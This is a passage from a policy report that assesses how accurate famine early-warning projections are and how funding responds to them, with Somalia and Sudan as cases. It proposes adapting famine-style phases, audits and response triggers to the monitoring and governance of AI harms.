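A score of 1 would mean perfect projections, and 0 would mean projections no better than persistence. Both percentages are rounded, so the true score could be from about 0.04 to 0.12, and even 0.12 is low. The same projections would score 0.33 against the rule that repeats last year's phase, so anyone quoting a skill score has to name the comparison.

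Much of FEWS NET's accuracy comes from countries where conditions are stable. Its projections were right about 92% of the time in Uganda, where most areas are in Phase 1 most of the time. They did equally well in Cameroon, where there is more hunger but its causes change slowly. They were right 60% of the time in South Sudan and 57% in Somalia. FEWS NET could therefore raise its average accuracy by monitoring more countries like Uganda, even if its projections for the countries it already covers did not improve.

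Bertetti and colleagues also found that 98.7% of projections were within one phase of the later assessment. An error of one phase can still be serious, because a single phase separates districts that officially need urgent help from those that do not.

### Warning of new crises

A persistence forecast can never warn of a new crisis, because it assumes that current conditions will continue. Recall in places where conditions are worsening is therefore a better test of an early warning system than overall accuracy.

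*Predicting food crises using news streams* (Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger, 2023) tested how well FEWS NET forecast outbreaks in 21 countries between 2009 and 2020. It defined an outbreak as a district's rise to Phase 3 or worse for at least two reporting periods in a row. FEWS NET predicted 51% of the outbreaks (its recall), and 71% of its warnings were correct (its precision). A persistence forecast, which assumes that the current phase will continue, would have missed every outbreak. On this evidence, FEWS NET seems a good deal more useful than a skill score of 0.08 suggests.

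The researchers' own statistical models did better still. The best one combined measures such as rainfall, food prices and conflict deaths with how often news articles about a district mentioned terms such as "pests". It predicted 1,677 of 1,852 outbreaks, or 91%, and 80% of the outbreaks it predicted occurred. Adding FEWS NET's forecasts to the model made almost no difference. The comparison favours the models somewhat, since the researchers built and tested them on past data, while FEWS NET's analysts had to publish before they knew the outcome. The researchers also trained the models on FEWS NET's classifications, so the models could not replace the people who make those classifications.

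FEWS NET's accuracy tends to fall when conditions are bad or changing. *How accurate is food security early warning?* (Choularton and Krishnamurthy, 2019) found high overall accuracy in Ethiopia between 2011 and mid-2017. Accuracy was lower in the north-east, where people are often short of food, and dropped during the El Niño of 2015–2016, a Pacific warming that disrupts rainfall. *Dealing with uncertainty in famine predictions* (Krishnamurthy, Choularton and Kareiva, 2020) extended the work to the Greater Horn of Africa. According to a summary by Bertetti and colleagues, most of the error there came from climate disasters and conflict that the analysts had not foreseen.

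Some of the inaccurate projections were too pessimistic. In summer 2020, FEWS NET overestimated how quickly COVID-19 would increase hunger and projected an emergency in parts of Yemen and Sudan, but it did not happen. Backer and Billing found that accuracy dropped sharply as severity rose, and that the errors were more often overestimates than underestimates.

### Two systems in Somalia

Seyffer and colleagues scored FEWS NET and the IPC side by side, for Somalia between 2017 and 2025.

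| | FEWS NET | IPC |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead the projection looks | Usually 4–8 months | About 1–6 months |
| Month used for the check | First month of the projection period | Month after the period ends |
| Number of periods checked | 24 | 12 |
| Phase was right | 61.8% | 64.5% |
| Phase was too severe | 26.6% | 22.0% |
| Phase was not severe enough | 11.6% | 13.6% |

The IPC's small lead doesn't show that its projections are better, because the two systems publish on different schedules and the researchers had to use different pairing rules. They checked a FEWS NET projection for February to May against conditions in February, so an error about April would not count. They checked an IPC projection for the same months against conditions in June, so it could be right for the whole period and still be marked wrong. But FEWS NET usually had to project further ahead. These differences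 may not cancel out, and the comparison covers only 12 periods.

Both systems did worst in the phases that matter most. When either system projected Phase 3 or Phase 4, the later assessment agreed less than half the time, and a projection of Phase 4 was more often followed by a lower phase than by Phase 4. These figures measure precision, so they do not show how many actual emergencies the analysts had projected. Part of this pattern is unavoidable. A projection of Phase 4 can only be too mild if the district reaches Phase 5, which is very rare, so almost all wrong projections of Phase 4 are too severe. Wrong projections of Phase 1 are always too mild, because there is no lower phase.

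The averages are a better guide to bias. FEWS NET's projections averaged 2.43 on the five-phase scale and its current assessments averaged 2.26, a difference of 0.17. The IPC's projections averaged 2.30 and its current assessments 2.28. In some southern and central districts, FEWS NET projected Phase 4 or worse for 20–30% of months, while the IPC did so for no more than 10%.

Evidence from other countries also suggests that the IPC has little bias in its projections. In 2022 it commissioned the first outside study of its accuracy, partly from the researchers who later published the finding that working groups undercount hunger. According to the EDGE Lab (2024), Kathy Baylis's research group at UC Santa Barbara, the study found no systematic over- or under-projection. Individual projections can still be too optimistic or too pessimistic. The Food Security Portal reports that conditions in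 southern and eastern Madagascar in December 2025 and January 2026 were worse than the IPC's July 2025 analysis had projected.

Seyffer and colleagues regard over-projection as a sensible precaution, since missing a crisis can do more damage than a false alarm. But if analysts raise the phase to be safe, readers can't tell which phase they expect. Analysts could instead, for example, project Phase 3 and add that Phase 4 has a 40% chance. Readers most worried about missing an emergency could then act on that 40% chance.

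### Uncertain outcomes

All these studies check projections against later classifications, usually made by the same organisation. Seyffer and colleagues therefore call their work a test of internal consistency. Analysts who projected Phase 3 may be more likely to find Phase 3 later, which would make the accuracy scores too high. If analysts undercount hunger in current assessments, as IPC groups seem to, an accurate projection could look too pessimistic.

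Ayod county in South Sudan came close to the famine threshold for deaths in 2017. *Anatomy of a famine* describes how analysts had three conflicting surveys from the same few months. The first version of one survey gave a rate of 2.03 deaths from causes other than injury per 10,000 people a day, just above the threshold of 2. In the final report, the surveyors counted deaths over the previous 126 days instead of 107, and the rate fell to 1.89. Someone scoring a famine projection for Ayod could have called it right or wrong on deaths, depending on which version of the survey they used.

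*Inside the black box*, a working paper on 1,849 IPC assessments, found that nearly all of them followed the IPC's guidance, but that the guidance allows a wide range of results from the same indicators. It also found some evidence that groups weighted the indicators differently over time, even in the same place. The paper cites field research in which observers found it extremely hard to tell households in Phase 4 from households in Phase 5.

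A different method of measuring hunger would give partly different answers. Tulane University (2025) compared IPC classifications with results from CARI, a separate World Food Programme method, in 1,044 areas of 11 countries. The two methods agreed only moderately on individual areas. They agreed better on which countries had widespread crisis, and CARI identified 80% of the cases the IPC did. Neither method gives the true answer, and the comparison isn't fully independent because the World Food Programme supplies much of the IPC's data.

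A warning can also prevent the event it describes. Howe, Fitzpatrick and Maxwell (2024), in *Five levels of famine prevention*, report that only 29% of the famine forecasts in Backer and Billing's study came true. They suggest that some of the forecasts may have prompted aid that stopped a famine. (They describe the 84% as accuracy in identifying crises, but Backer and Billing give it as the figure for all phases.)

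The score alone doesn't show how often a warning prompted aid that prevented the projected outcome. The World Peace Foundation's *Contemporary Famines and Near-Famines* (2025) records that the Famine Review Committee found a risk of famine in south-western Somalia in April and November 2022. The IPC's later list of famines includes none there. Aid or better luck may have averted a famine, or the risk may have been smaller than the committee thought. Seyffer and colleagues doubt that heeded warnings explain much of the over-projection in Somalia, because agencies there had seldom acted on forecasts during the period they studied. FEWS NET's projections also allow for aid that will probably arrive, so aid can make a sound projection look wrong only if the analysts did not expect it.

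Famines are also too rare for a reliable score. The IPC counted four in the fifteen years to October 2024. PreventionWeb's *2026 Global report on food crises* (2026) records 2025 as the first year in its ten editions with two famines, in parts of Gaza and Sudan. If analysts projected ten famines and three happened, the long-run share of their projections that prove correct could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Many of the map squares behind Backer and Billing's 29% could also belong to the same famine, so one correctly forecast famine could count as dozens of successes.

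### A public record of every prediction

The studies above examined old projections, and their designers could choose what to count after the outcomes were public. *CERES* (Pedersen, 2026) describes an automated system designed to avoid this. Each week since March 2026, CERES has estimated the chances that each of 43 countries will be in Phase 3 or worse, Phase 4 or worse, and Phase 5 in 90 days. It combines data on rainfall, vegetation, conflict, cereal prices and food consumption with the latest IPC phase.

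Each prediction gets a time stamp and an identification number and goes into a public archive, which the company promises never to edit. After 90 days, software compares the prediction with the latest IPC classification. For the chance of Phase 3 or worse, it uses the *Brier score*:

*Brier score = (p − o)²*

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the crisis happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the crisis happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Over many forecasts, forecasters get the best average score by stating the probabilities they actually believe.

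Pedersen also announced in advance which measures the project would publish and when, which makes it harder to report only the flattering ones. The first Brier scores were due in June 2026, after at least 100 predictions. A test of whether events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time needs at least 500 predictions and is due in March 2027.

Pedersen acknowledges that the checks in the March 2026 paper do not show that CERES can forecast. The system gave high probabilities to four past crises, including the Somali famine of 2011, but Pedersen knew about them when choosing how much weight to give each type of data. All four were severe, so a program that always gave a probability of 100% would have scored perfectly. The paper also gives a Brier score of 0.2275 for always forecasting 65%, but the correct score for four crises that all happened is 0.35², or 0.1225. A further test on about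 17 cases set aside from a collection of 87 is also weak evidence, because Pedersen had already used the whole collection to set the weights.

Good results from the live archive would need careful interpretation. The main planned measure compares CERES with the long-run frequency of crises, which is easier to beat than persistence. In the four past cases, persistence scored 0.0494, much better than the constant 65% forecast. There will also be less evidence than the number of predictions suggests. CERES makes 43 predictions a week, or 2,236 a year, but the IPC typically publishes only every three to six months for each country. This means there will be between 86 and 172 new outcomes a year, and many predictions will be scored against the same outcome.

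Pedersen designed and tested the system alone and founded the company that sells subscriptions to it. However, the data are free, and the project plans an outside review. Anyone can compare the archived predictions with persistence (a forecast of no change), and such comparisons may prove more useful than the forecasting model.

### Do people agree on how severe an AI harm is?

People who monitor AI harms have no projections to check yet, but they can already test whether competent raters give the same harm the same rating. If raters disagree, whether a projection counts as correct could depend on who makes the later assessment.

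MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small trial in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each read the reports on ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. They independently rated the severity of each incident in ten categories of harm, which gave 100 pairs of ratings. They also assigned each incident a risk level under the EU's AI Act and sorted the incidents by cause and type of risk.

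MIT measured agreement on severity with a *quadratic weighted kappa*:

*kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)*

Quadratically weighted Cohen's kappa squares the gap between two ratings, so a gap of two levels counts four times as much as a gap of one. The reviewers' kappa for severity was 0.31, conventionally called "fair", meaning their weighted disagreement was 69% of what chance would produce. Their kappa for the AI Act's risk levels was 0.56, or "moderate", but it comes from only ten pairs of ratings.

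A test with two reviewers and ten incidents is too small to establish how reliable the scale is. The reviewers used only the database's reports, some of which were incomplete, and they might have agreed more with further training or clearer definitions. Still, an agreement score of 0.31 is low enough to be a concern when comparing severity from one quarter to the next, because a new reviewer's different ratings could be mistaken for a change in harm.

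The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on a single set of ratings. MIT compared eight language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Moonshot against these ratings. Several models agreed with the ratings on severity at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, but four of the eight did worse than chance on the AI Act's risk levels. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the better models, read the models' explanations and suggested five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, it agreed with the ratings at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other on severity, risk level and all three ways of sorting the incidents.

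MIT concludes that the models are about as accurate as people, but the comparison slightly favours the models. Each reviewer helped to write the agreed ratings, so either one would probably agree with those ratings more than with the other reviewer's first ratings. A fair test would compare a model and a new reviewer with ratings that neither had influenced. MIT also tested the clarified instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to improve them. It plans a larger study, with some incidents held back for the final check.

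A model can also be consistent without being right. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69%, yet Haiku was among the three models that agreed most closely with the reviewers on severity. A monitor that used one model for years would avoid changing reviewers, but it might repeat the same mistake in every assessment.

The trial covered single incidents. To test population phases, organisers could give two working groups the same evidence on a harm such as voice-cloning fraud in one country, and keep them apart until each had chosen a phase. If the groups often chose different phases, the definitions would need improving before anyone could judge the projections fairly.

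### An illustrative audit

An audit of AI projections could combine the CERES archive with the comparisons researchers have used for famine. The following version is only an illustration, and no organisation runs it.

1. Before each quarter starts, the forecasting group deposits its projection with an outside institution, such as a university library. The deposit includes the phase, the expected number of people, the probabilities, the assumptions, the definition of each phase and the sources that will decide the outcome.
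2. After the quarter, a separate group classifies the same months without seeing the projection. For a sample of cases, two groups do this independently and publish how often they agreed.
3. The auditors score the projection and a persistence forecast in the same way. They report precision and recall for countries that got worse, as well as overall accuracy.
4. The group publishes every error, its direction and the assumptions that failed. It does this even for projections that turned out right, because two mistakes can cancel out.
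5. Every two years, outside researchers repeat the calculations and check whether the group has changed anything in response to earlier findings.

Both the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the IPC have used outside researchers. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, the IMF has commissioned four outside studies of its economic forecasts, published in 1988, 1996, 2006 and 2013. The IPC's outside researchers recommended a follow-up after five years. AI monitoring would need more frequent checks, since most of the products under study would have changed completely in that time.

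If reports on one quarter are still arriving six months later, the auditors should score the projection for that quarter against the first assessment and again after a year. A company that replaces its detector for harmful conversations should run the old and new versions together for at least one quarter.

Projections are harder to score when a company heeds them, for example by withdrawing a product. The auditors could score these cases separately, but a forecasting group might then excuse any false alarm by claiming that a company had heeded it. To prevent this, the company would have to state its reason publicly when it acted, before anyone knew how the quarter had turned out.

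Checking whether the stated probabilities are accurate would take years. A well-calibrated group that made 40 projections at 75% could easily be right anywhere from about 62% to 88% of the time. Covering ten countries would produce 40 projections in a year, but one product release could affect all ten, so the projections would amount to far fewer than 40 independent tests.

### Scoring the illustrative projection

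The invented projection for sexual deepfakes can show how such an audit would work. The projection for April to June 2027 was Phase 4, with about 1,190 people (range 900 to 1,500) in Phase 4 or worse. The probabilities were 75% for Phase 4, 20% for a lower phase and 5% for Phase 5. The persistence forecast, which repeats the previous quarter's result, is Phase 4 with 1,200 people.

Suppose the later assessment finds either 1,250 or 940 people in Phase 4 or worse. A count of 940 is below the threshold of 1,000 and would put the country in Phase 2. The Brier score here adds the squared errors for the three possible results (Phase 4, a lower phase and Phase 5), so it ranges from 0 to 2.

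| | 1,250 people, Phase 4 | 940 people, Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the projected phase right? | Yes | No, two phases too severe |
| Was the number within the range? | Yes | Yes |
| Error in the projected number | 60 too low | 250 too high |
| Error in the persistence number | 50 too low | 260 too high |
| Brier score of the projection | 0.105 | 1.205 |
| Brier score of persistence | 0 | 2 |

For the second outcome, the calculation is 0.75² + (0.20 − 1)² + 0.05² = 1.205.

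If the assessment could be off by 10%, the true number might be above 1,000, and the projected phase might have been right. Scoring only the phase would still count the second result as a serious failure, so the auditors should publish both results, along with the uncertainty in the count.

They should also look for the assumption that failed. Use of image tools may have grown by 10% as expected while harm per user fell by about 21%, or the new removal service may have prevented 43% of cases from May onwards instead of 15%. Either would give about 940 people, but the second would be a good reason to fund the service for another year.

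If the stated probabilities were right, the group's score would average 0.395 over many such projections, compared with 0.5 for the persistence forecast, giving a skill score of 1 − 0.395/0.5, or 0.21. All of that skill comes from admitting uncertainty, because the group's best guess was the same phase that persistence gave. After a few years, the auditors could give the persistence forecast a probability too, based on how often phases had stayed the same. If that were about 75%, most of the group's advantage would disappear. To do better, the group would have to give higher probabilities of change in the quarters when the phase changed.

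## From warning to response

An accurate projection prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. Before the Somali famine of 2011, FEWS NET and FAO's Somalia unit warned donors for 11 months, but most of the money arrived after the UN declared a famine.

### Somalia, 2010–2012

The first warnings came in August 2010, when FEWS NET forecast poor rains because of La Niña, a cooling of the Pacific that often brings drought to East Africa (Center for Global Development, *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy*, 2011). FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) dates a specific warning of famine to March 2011. By July the two organisations had issued 78 bulletins and given more than 50 briefings, according to Bailey's *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (2012).

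| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2010 | FEWS NET forecasts poor rains |
| October 2010 | Deaths in southern and central Somalia rise above the usual level |
| March 2011 | FEWS NET and the FAO unit warn of famine |
| May 2011 | Deaths above the usual level pass 20,000 a month |
| 20 July 2011 | The UN declares famine in two regions; donors have given $309 million |
| 20 August 2011 | Donors have given $625 million |

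Donors gave more in the month after the declaration than in the previous seven months. Aid agencies had also not increased their funding requests before then, despite the warnings.

*Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia* (Checchi and Robinson, 2013) estimates that the emergency caused 258,000 deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, about half of them among children under five. The estimate depends on how many people would have died anyway, and other baselines give totals as low as 143,000. UN News (2013) reported a peak of about 30,000 deaths a month from May to August 2011. At that rate, roughly 80,000 people died between the start of May and the declaration on 20 July. Including the deaths from October to April, probably more than a third of the total came before the declaration.

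Because famine has a threshold for deaths, donors who wait for a declaration are waiting for people to die.

### Why the money came late

Bailey interviewed 30 people from donors, aid agencies and early warning systems, and found that officials had good personal reasons to wait. If an official pays for early action and the rains then arrive, the money looks wasted and others can trace the decision to that official. An official who waits until a disaster is obvious rarely gets the blame. Some agencies also kept no record of who had decided what. At one agency, local staff were slow to raise the alarm because they feared overspending their budget, unaware that the agency's funding rules would have prevented this.

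People had also grown used to bad news from Somalia. Chris Hillbruner of FEWS NET called this a "normalization of crisis" in The Week's *How famine killed 133,000 kids in Somalia*. One aid worker told Bailey that the map of Somalia was red every year.

Somalia had special obstacles too. The Islamist group al-Shabaab controlled the famine areas and had banned the World Food Programme and most large charities. The US and other donors restricted aid there under their counter-terrorism rules, and negotiating a way around those rules took months. According to the Feinstein International Center's *Do Famine Declarations Really Lead to Increased Funding?*, the solution came at about the same time as the declaration. The new money therefore can't all be attributed to the declaration, and money given earlier might not have reached everyone who needed it.

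The Feinstein study compares funding in the four months before and after 16 famine declarations, warnings and similar findings between 2011 and 2022. After the Somali declaration, funding was about 11 times as high as before. But funding rose in only seven of the 16 cases. It more than doubled in five, three of them in Somalia. Four months is a crude window, since most donors fix their budgets long in advance. Still, the figures give little support to the common belief that a declaration reliably increases funding.

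### Early money in 2022

Donors responded sooner two severe droughts later. In April 2022 analysts announced a risk of famine in southern and central Somalia. Donors had committed or paid $366 million in the previous four months, and they committed or paid $1.1 billion from April to July. Most of the increase came from USAID, which had been getting internal warnings from FEWS NET since late 2021. Some of the increase may therefore have been a response to those private warnings rather than the public one.

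Analysts projected a famine for later that year, but the IPC never classified one. The Global Public Policy Institute's evaluation of the aid response, *IAHE* (2025), concludes that aid helped prevent famine. It estimates that the drought caused 74,700 deaths and that there would have been tens of thousands more, if not hundreds of thousands, without the larger response.

That range is too wide to be a measurement. The evaluation is based on 153 interviews with people in the aid system, consultations with 381 Somalis in affected communities, and a review of documents and data. The committee that launched the expanded response also chose the evaluators, but they still criticised the response. They found that the sudden inflow of aid increased the risk of theft and diversion and influenced where displaced people fled, and that water and sanitation lagged behind food throughout 2022.

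There is some independent evidence that aid matters. In their statistical model of the earlier famine, Checchi and Robinson found that deaths rose most where wages bought little food and aid was also absent, by more than the two effects added together. But nobody can observe Somalia in 2022 without the aid, and the Feinstein researchers call the extra money only part of the reason famine did not follow. It seems safe to say that aid saved many lives, but it is plausible rather than proven that aid kept the worst areas out of Phase 5.

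Many people still died even though famine was avoided. *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* (Ouchtar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) estimates 71,100 excess deaths between January 2022 and June 2024, with a range from 28,200 to 125,100. About nine in ten were children under five. The total is a little over a quarter of the toll in 2010–2012, though the two studies cover different areas and lengths of time. It is close to the paper's estimate of 79,600 for the drought of 2017–2019, when donors had also responded to a projection instead of waiting for a declaration. Ouchtar and colleagues conclude that better data and faster responses have not been enough by themselves. They could not get usable data on who received aid, so they could not model how many more people would have died without it.

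### Agreeing on the trigger in advance

*Anticipatory action* is meant to take the decision to respond away from nervous officials. Before any crisis, an aid organisation and its donors agree on a threshold, a sum of money and a list of actions. When a forecast crosses the threshold, the money goes out. In Zimbabwe, for example, the Red Cross used two triggers. The first was a forecast of El Niño or La Niña, and the second, which started the work on food, was a FEWS NET projection of Phase 4.

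The Red Cross approved a similar protocol for drought in Somalia in 2024. It has two conditions:

- **Drought.** A forecast of a rainfall index, which compares 12 months of rain with what is normal for the place, crosses a set level.
- **Hunger.** An index built from FEWS NET's projected phases, which gives more weight to areas with more people, crosses another.

The plan releases money only when both conditions are met. A drought does less damage where families have healthy herds and savings, so a trigger based on rainfall alone would sometimes release money for people who could manage without it. Food insecurity alone is not enough either, because it might come from fighting, which a drought plan is not designed for.

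Requiring two conditions cuts false alarms but also misses more crises. Suppose each condition is met in 80% of crises and 20% of harmless seasons. If the two were independent, both would be met in 64% of crises and 4% of harmless seasons. In practice drought and hunger tend to occur together, so the protocol would probably miss fewer crises and prevent fewer false alarms than in this example.

Aid organisations use the phrase *acting in vain* for spending money on a crisis that never comes. A simple rule shows how much of this is worth accepting. Acting early makes sense when

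*p × L > C*

where *p* is the chance of the crisis, *L* is the loss that early action would prevent, and *C* is the cost of acting. If a $2 million cash programme would prevent $6 million of losses, it is worth starting whenever the chance of a crisis is above one in three. A trigger that was right 45 times in 100 would spend $200 million and prevent losses of $270 million, even though most of the programmes turned out to be unnecessary. If it were right only 25 times, it would prevent just $150 million.

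Those odds are realistic, since Seyffer and colleagues found that Phase 4 projections in Somalia seldom came true. Cash sent to a district that ends up in Phase 3 is still useful because people there also need urgent help. But the rule assumes there is enough money for every alarm. If a fund can pay out only once a year, a false alarm in February could leave nothing for a real crisis in August.

Bailey suggests limiting the cost by releasing money in stages. A first warning would trigger funding for planning and for measures that are useful whatever happens. Larger sums would follow as later evidence confirmed the danger.

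### When FEWS NET went dark

Somalia's drought protocol was triggered in January 2025, just as the freeze on US aid shut down FEWS NET. Anticipation Hub's *Food insecurity data for anticipatory action* describes how the Somali Red Crescent and its partners had to consider whether IPC projections could replace FEWS NET's.

IPC projections could not simply replace FEWS NET's, because FEWS NET projects Phase 4 or worse in Somalia much more often than the IPC does. In a district that FEWS NET projected at Phase 4 or worse for 25% of months and the IPC for 10%, a simple trigger set at Phase 4 would have been on alert for 27 of the 108 months from 2017 to 2025 with FEWS NET's data, and for about 11 with the IPC's. Anyone who swapped the data but kept the threshold would have unintentionally made the trigger less sensitive.

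The remedy is to recalibrate, for instance by lowering the threshold for IPC data until it would have been crossed about as often in the past. That requires a good record of past projections, but the IPC's district-level data for Somalia have a gap from June 2021 to July 2022, during the worst drought in decades. Seyffer and colleagues published their comparison in June 2026, about 17 months after the protocol's users needed it.

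FEWS NET was publishing outlooks again by October 2025, though its data on Somalia stopped for a time in 2026. The IPC kept operating, but it depended partly on FEWS NET, which limited its value as a backup. Devex's *As famine data dries up, can AI step in?* reports that the collapse of FEWS NET crippled the IPC's ability to gather data.

One government had paid for the warning and for much of the response, so when Washington cut foreign aid, both were at risk together.

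AI monitoring could easily end up with the same weakness. The best-known estimate of how many chatbot users show signs of psychosis or mania comes from OpenAI, and a trigger tied to that figure would stop working if OpenAI stopped publishing it. A safer plan would name a second source in advance, such as hospital admissions or a survey, with a threshold already tested for it. The plan would also require a search for other evidence when data go missing, because otherwise a company could prevent an alarm by withholding its figures.

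### Who can act on an AI warning

The United States has begun to write guidance on AI incidents. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan directs NIST, the standards agency, to work with industry so that standards and response teams cover AI. The plan also mentions "fly-away kits", the equipment such teams carry to an emergency. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at NIST's workshop in May 2026, proposes dividing incidents into attacks on AI systems, such as the theft of a model, and harm from misuse or malfunction. NIST plans to update its cybersecurity incident advice to cover the attacks and to write new recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

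The second category includes chatbots that encourage delusions or self-harm, which is closer to what a famine-style monitor would track than most security planning is. But the work will concentrate on national security and public safety, and NIST can't order a company to do anything; only a regulator or a court can. The Federal Trade Commission can demand information from companies and act against unfair or deceptive practices, and state attorneys general can sue.

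In the EU, the European Commission has more direct powers over the developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information and access, and under Article 93 of the AI Act it can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission could use a Phase 4 classification as evidence, but it would still have to show that the case met the Act's own legal tests.

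In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests advanced models by agreement with their developers, but orders have to come from regulators such as Ofcom. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act and can fine the services the Act covers or ask a court to block them.

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* describes this division as a general problem. The institutes with the most technical knowledge have no enforcement power, partly because companies might stop cooperating with them if they had it. Regulators that have this power often lack the expertise, and few formal channels connect them with the institutes.

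Its report on the December 2025 expert session also warns that many organisations have response plans they have never practised. Among the ideas that gained support there were:

- proof that a company can respond to incidents before it releases a high-risk system;
- regular exercises with realistic scenarios, as in aviation and nuclear power;
- emergency powers for governments, with explicit thresholds for using them and a named leader;
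- *circuit breakers*, which stop a system automatically when a measure of risk passes a set limit.

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading when prices fall too fast. Similar breakers would suit AI harms that a company can see on its own servers within minutes. In the Grok case, a limit on flagged sexual images per hour could have paused the feature on the first day. But a circuit breaker can't detect dependence that builds up over a year.

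Participants disagreed over how much to require before any harm has occurred. Supporters of precaution argued that some harms spread too fast to undo. Opponents answered that precautionary rules are speculative and burdensome, and that politicians will struggle to defend them against charges of overreach. The famine record partly supports both sides. Waiting for proof led to many deaths in 2011, but half or more of the Phase 4 projections in Somalia would have looked like overreach afterwards.

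### An illustrative response table

No organisation appears to have tied phases of AI harm to particular actions. The table below illustrates how one might do so for psychological harm from chatbots in an EU country. Each phase adds to the actions of the phases above it.

| Phase | Action | Responsible body | How it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimal | Quarterly monitoring | Working group | Automatically |
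| 2. Stressed | Monthly monitoring; public advice on warning signs | Working group; health ministry | Automatically |
| 3. Crisis | Demand for company data; warnings to users; more money for helplines; notice to other countries | EU AI Office; developers; health ministry | Automatically, within a week |
| 4. Emergency | Temporary limits on the features responsible, such as companion modes | European Commission | Decision within 14 days, with published reasons |
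| 5. Catastrophe | Suspension of the product; emergency mental health care | European Commission; health ministry | Decision within 48 hours, with published reasons |

The order follows the rule for acting in vain. A warning on the screen costs little, so it is worth showing even when the chance of serious harm is small. If it costs €1 million and would prevent €20 million of harm, a 5% chance is enough to break even. Suspending a product that millions of people rely on costs far more. If it costs €60 million and would prevent €100 million of harm, the chance must be above 60% for the suspension to be worthwhile. Putting a money value on someone's mental health is uncomfortable, but a warning would still be justified at a lower chance of harm than a suspension even if the values were quite different.

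Other countries receive notice as early as Phase 3, because notifying them takes little effort and the same chatbot is usually sold there too. Their health ministries could then check their own figures before users there are harmed.

The table also needs to specify whether a projected phase is enough to trigger a response. Food aid has to start on a projection because grain and cash take months to reach people. A company can limit a software feature in an afternoon, so the Commission could usually wait for a current assessment with at least a medium evidence grade. Helplines are more like food aid, since training staff takes months. A sensible rule would release money for helplines on a projection of Phase 3, but start the 14-day clock for limits on a product only on an assessment of Phase 4.

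### How automatic should it be?

The main argument for automatic triggers is that officials may delay when the decision is left to them. In 2011 they had warnings and money but also reasons to wait, and they waited. With an agreed threshold, someone has to justify not acting once it is reached. A threshold also saves time, which matters because an AI product can reach millions of people in a week. Developers benefit too, because they can see in advance what will happen at each phase and design safeguards to stay below it.

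However, phases of AI harm would rest on much weaker measurements than phases of hunger. In the invented example of sexual deepfakes, a modest fall in harm per user could move the country from Phase 4 to Phase 2. An automatic limit on image tools would then be lifted the next day, and might be reimposed the following quarter. Automatically suspending a product would also be hard to defend in court if reviewers agreed as little on severity as they did in MIT's trial.

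Limits on a product can also do harm. Some people use chatbots because they can't afford a therapist or are awake at three in the morning, and a suspension would cut them off with no notice. Others would switch to a model they can download, which has fewer safeguards and leaves no record that anyone can monitor. The aid response in Somalia had similar side effects when people moved to where the aid was.

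A fixed trigger can also respond only to what its designers thought to measure. The Somali protocol covers drought, so it would not release money for a locust plague in a year of good rain, however hungry people became. AI products change faster than the causes of famine, so a list of triggers would go out of date sooner. Officials would need to keep the power to act when no threshold had been crossed.

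The IPC leaves decisions on aid to others, so its analysts can debate a phase without also deciding a budget. If a Phase 4 classification automatically led to a product's closure, every meeting of the working group would turn into a debate about whether to close it.

A reasonable compromise is to automate the steps that need few resources and are easy to reverse, and to set a deadline for deciding on the rest. Under the table above, a Phase 4 classification requires a named official to decide within 14 days and publish the reasons, even for doing nothing, but it does not limit anything by itself. This rule would have addressed two of the problems Bailey found, unclear responsibility and missing records, without restricting a product automatically on the basis of a noisy measurement.

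Two further rules would reduce how often limits switch on and off near a threshold. Any limit could expire after, say, 60 days unless the Commission renewed it, and the level for lifting a limit could be lower than the level for imposing it. In the deepfake example, limits might become possible at 1,000 people in Phase 4 or worse and end only when the number fell below 800. A fall to 940 would then leave them in place until the next assessment.

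## Adversaries and interested parties

People have more reason to influence a classification when it triggers a larger response. War drives most of today's food crises, and the warring parties often care a great deal which phase famine analysts choose. Masri, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *An elaborate global system exists to prevent famine. It's failing*, report that governments or rebels in Sudan, Ethiopia and Yemen blocked or falsified the data going to the IPC, or tried to suppress its findings.

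### Sudan's withdrawal

Sudan's army has been fighting a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), since April 2023. The army-backed government headed the IPC's working group in the country, so one of the warring sides led the analysis of hunger there.

In January 2024 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) measured the upper arms of 659 randomly chosen children in Zamzam, a camp of about 500,000 displaced people in North Darfur. Almost 25% were acutely malnourished. The IPC's famine threshold is 15% for arm measurements and 30% for weight for height. The head of the state's health ministry said MSF had exaggerated to raise money. MSF published its findings in February, but the IPC did not report a famine in Zamzam until August.

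The government had a military reason to resist a famine finding, which would have increased the pressure to open a border crossing from Chad. It feared that weapons would reach the RSF through the crossing. When the agriculture minister raised such objections with the IPC, its programme manager, Jose Lopez, replied that they went beyond the purpose of a famine review. Meanwhile, satellite images of Zamzam's graveyards showed at least 1.6 new graves a day in March 2024 and at least 4 a day by November.

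In October 2024 Sudan's government temporarily halted the next analysis. According to McNeill, Eltahir and colleagues' *Global hunger monitor says famine in war-torn Sudan is spreading* (2024), the group stopped short of finding a famine after work resumed, and the Famine Review Committee later said the group had left out key malnutrition data. On 23 December, the day before the committee's report came out, the government suspended its participation in the IPC. In a letter described in Reuters' *Sudan drops out of hunger-monitor system on eve of famine report* (2024), the minister said that the IPC had no up-to-date figures on malnutrition or crops, that the growing season had gone well, and that nobody could collect reliable data in RSF territory. The New Arab's *Sudan government rejects UN-backed famine declaration* reports that the foreign ministry also said the IPC had not consulted the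 government's technical team on the final version.

Some of this was fair, since the data from RSF territory were limited. But the government was partly responsible for that, and a good national harvest does little for people in a besieged camp.

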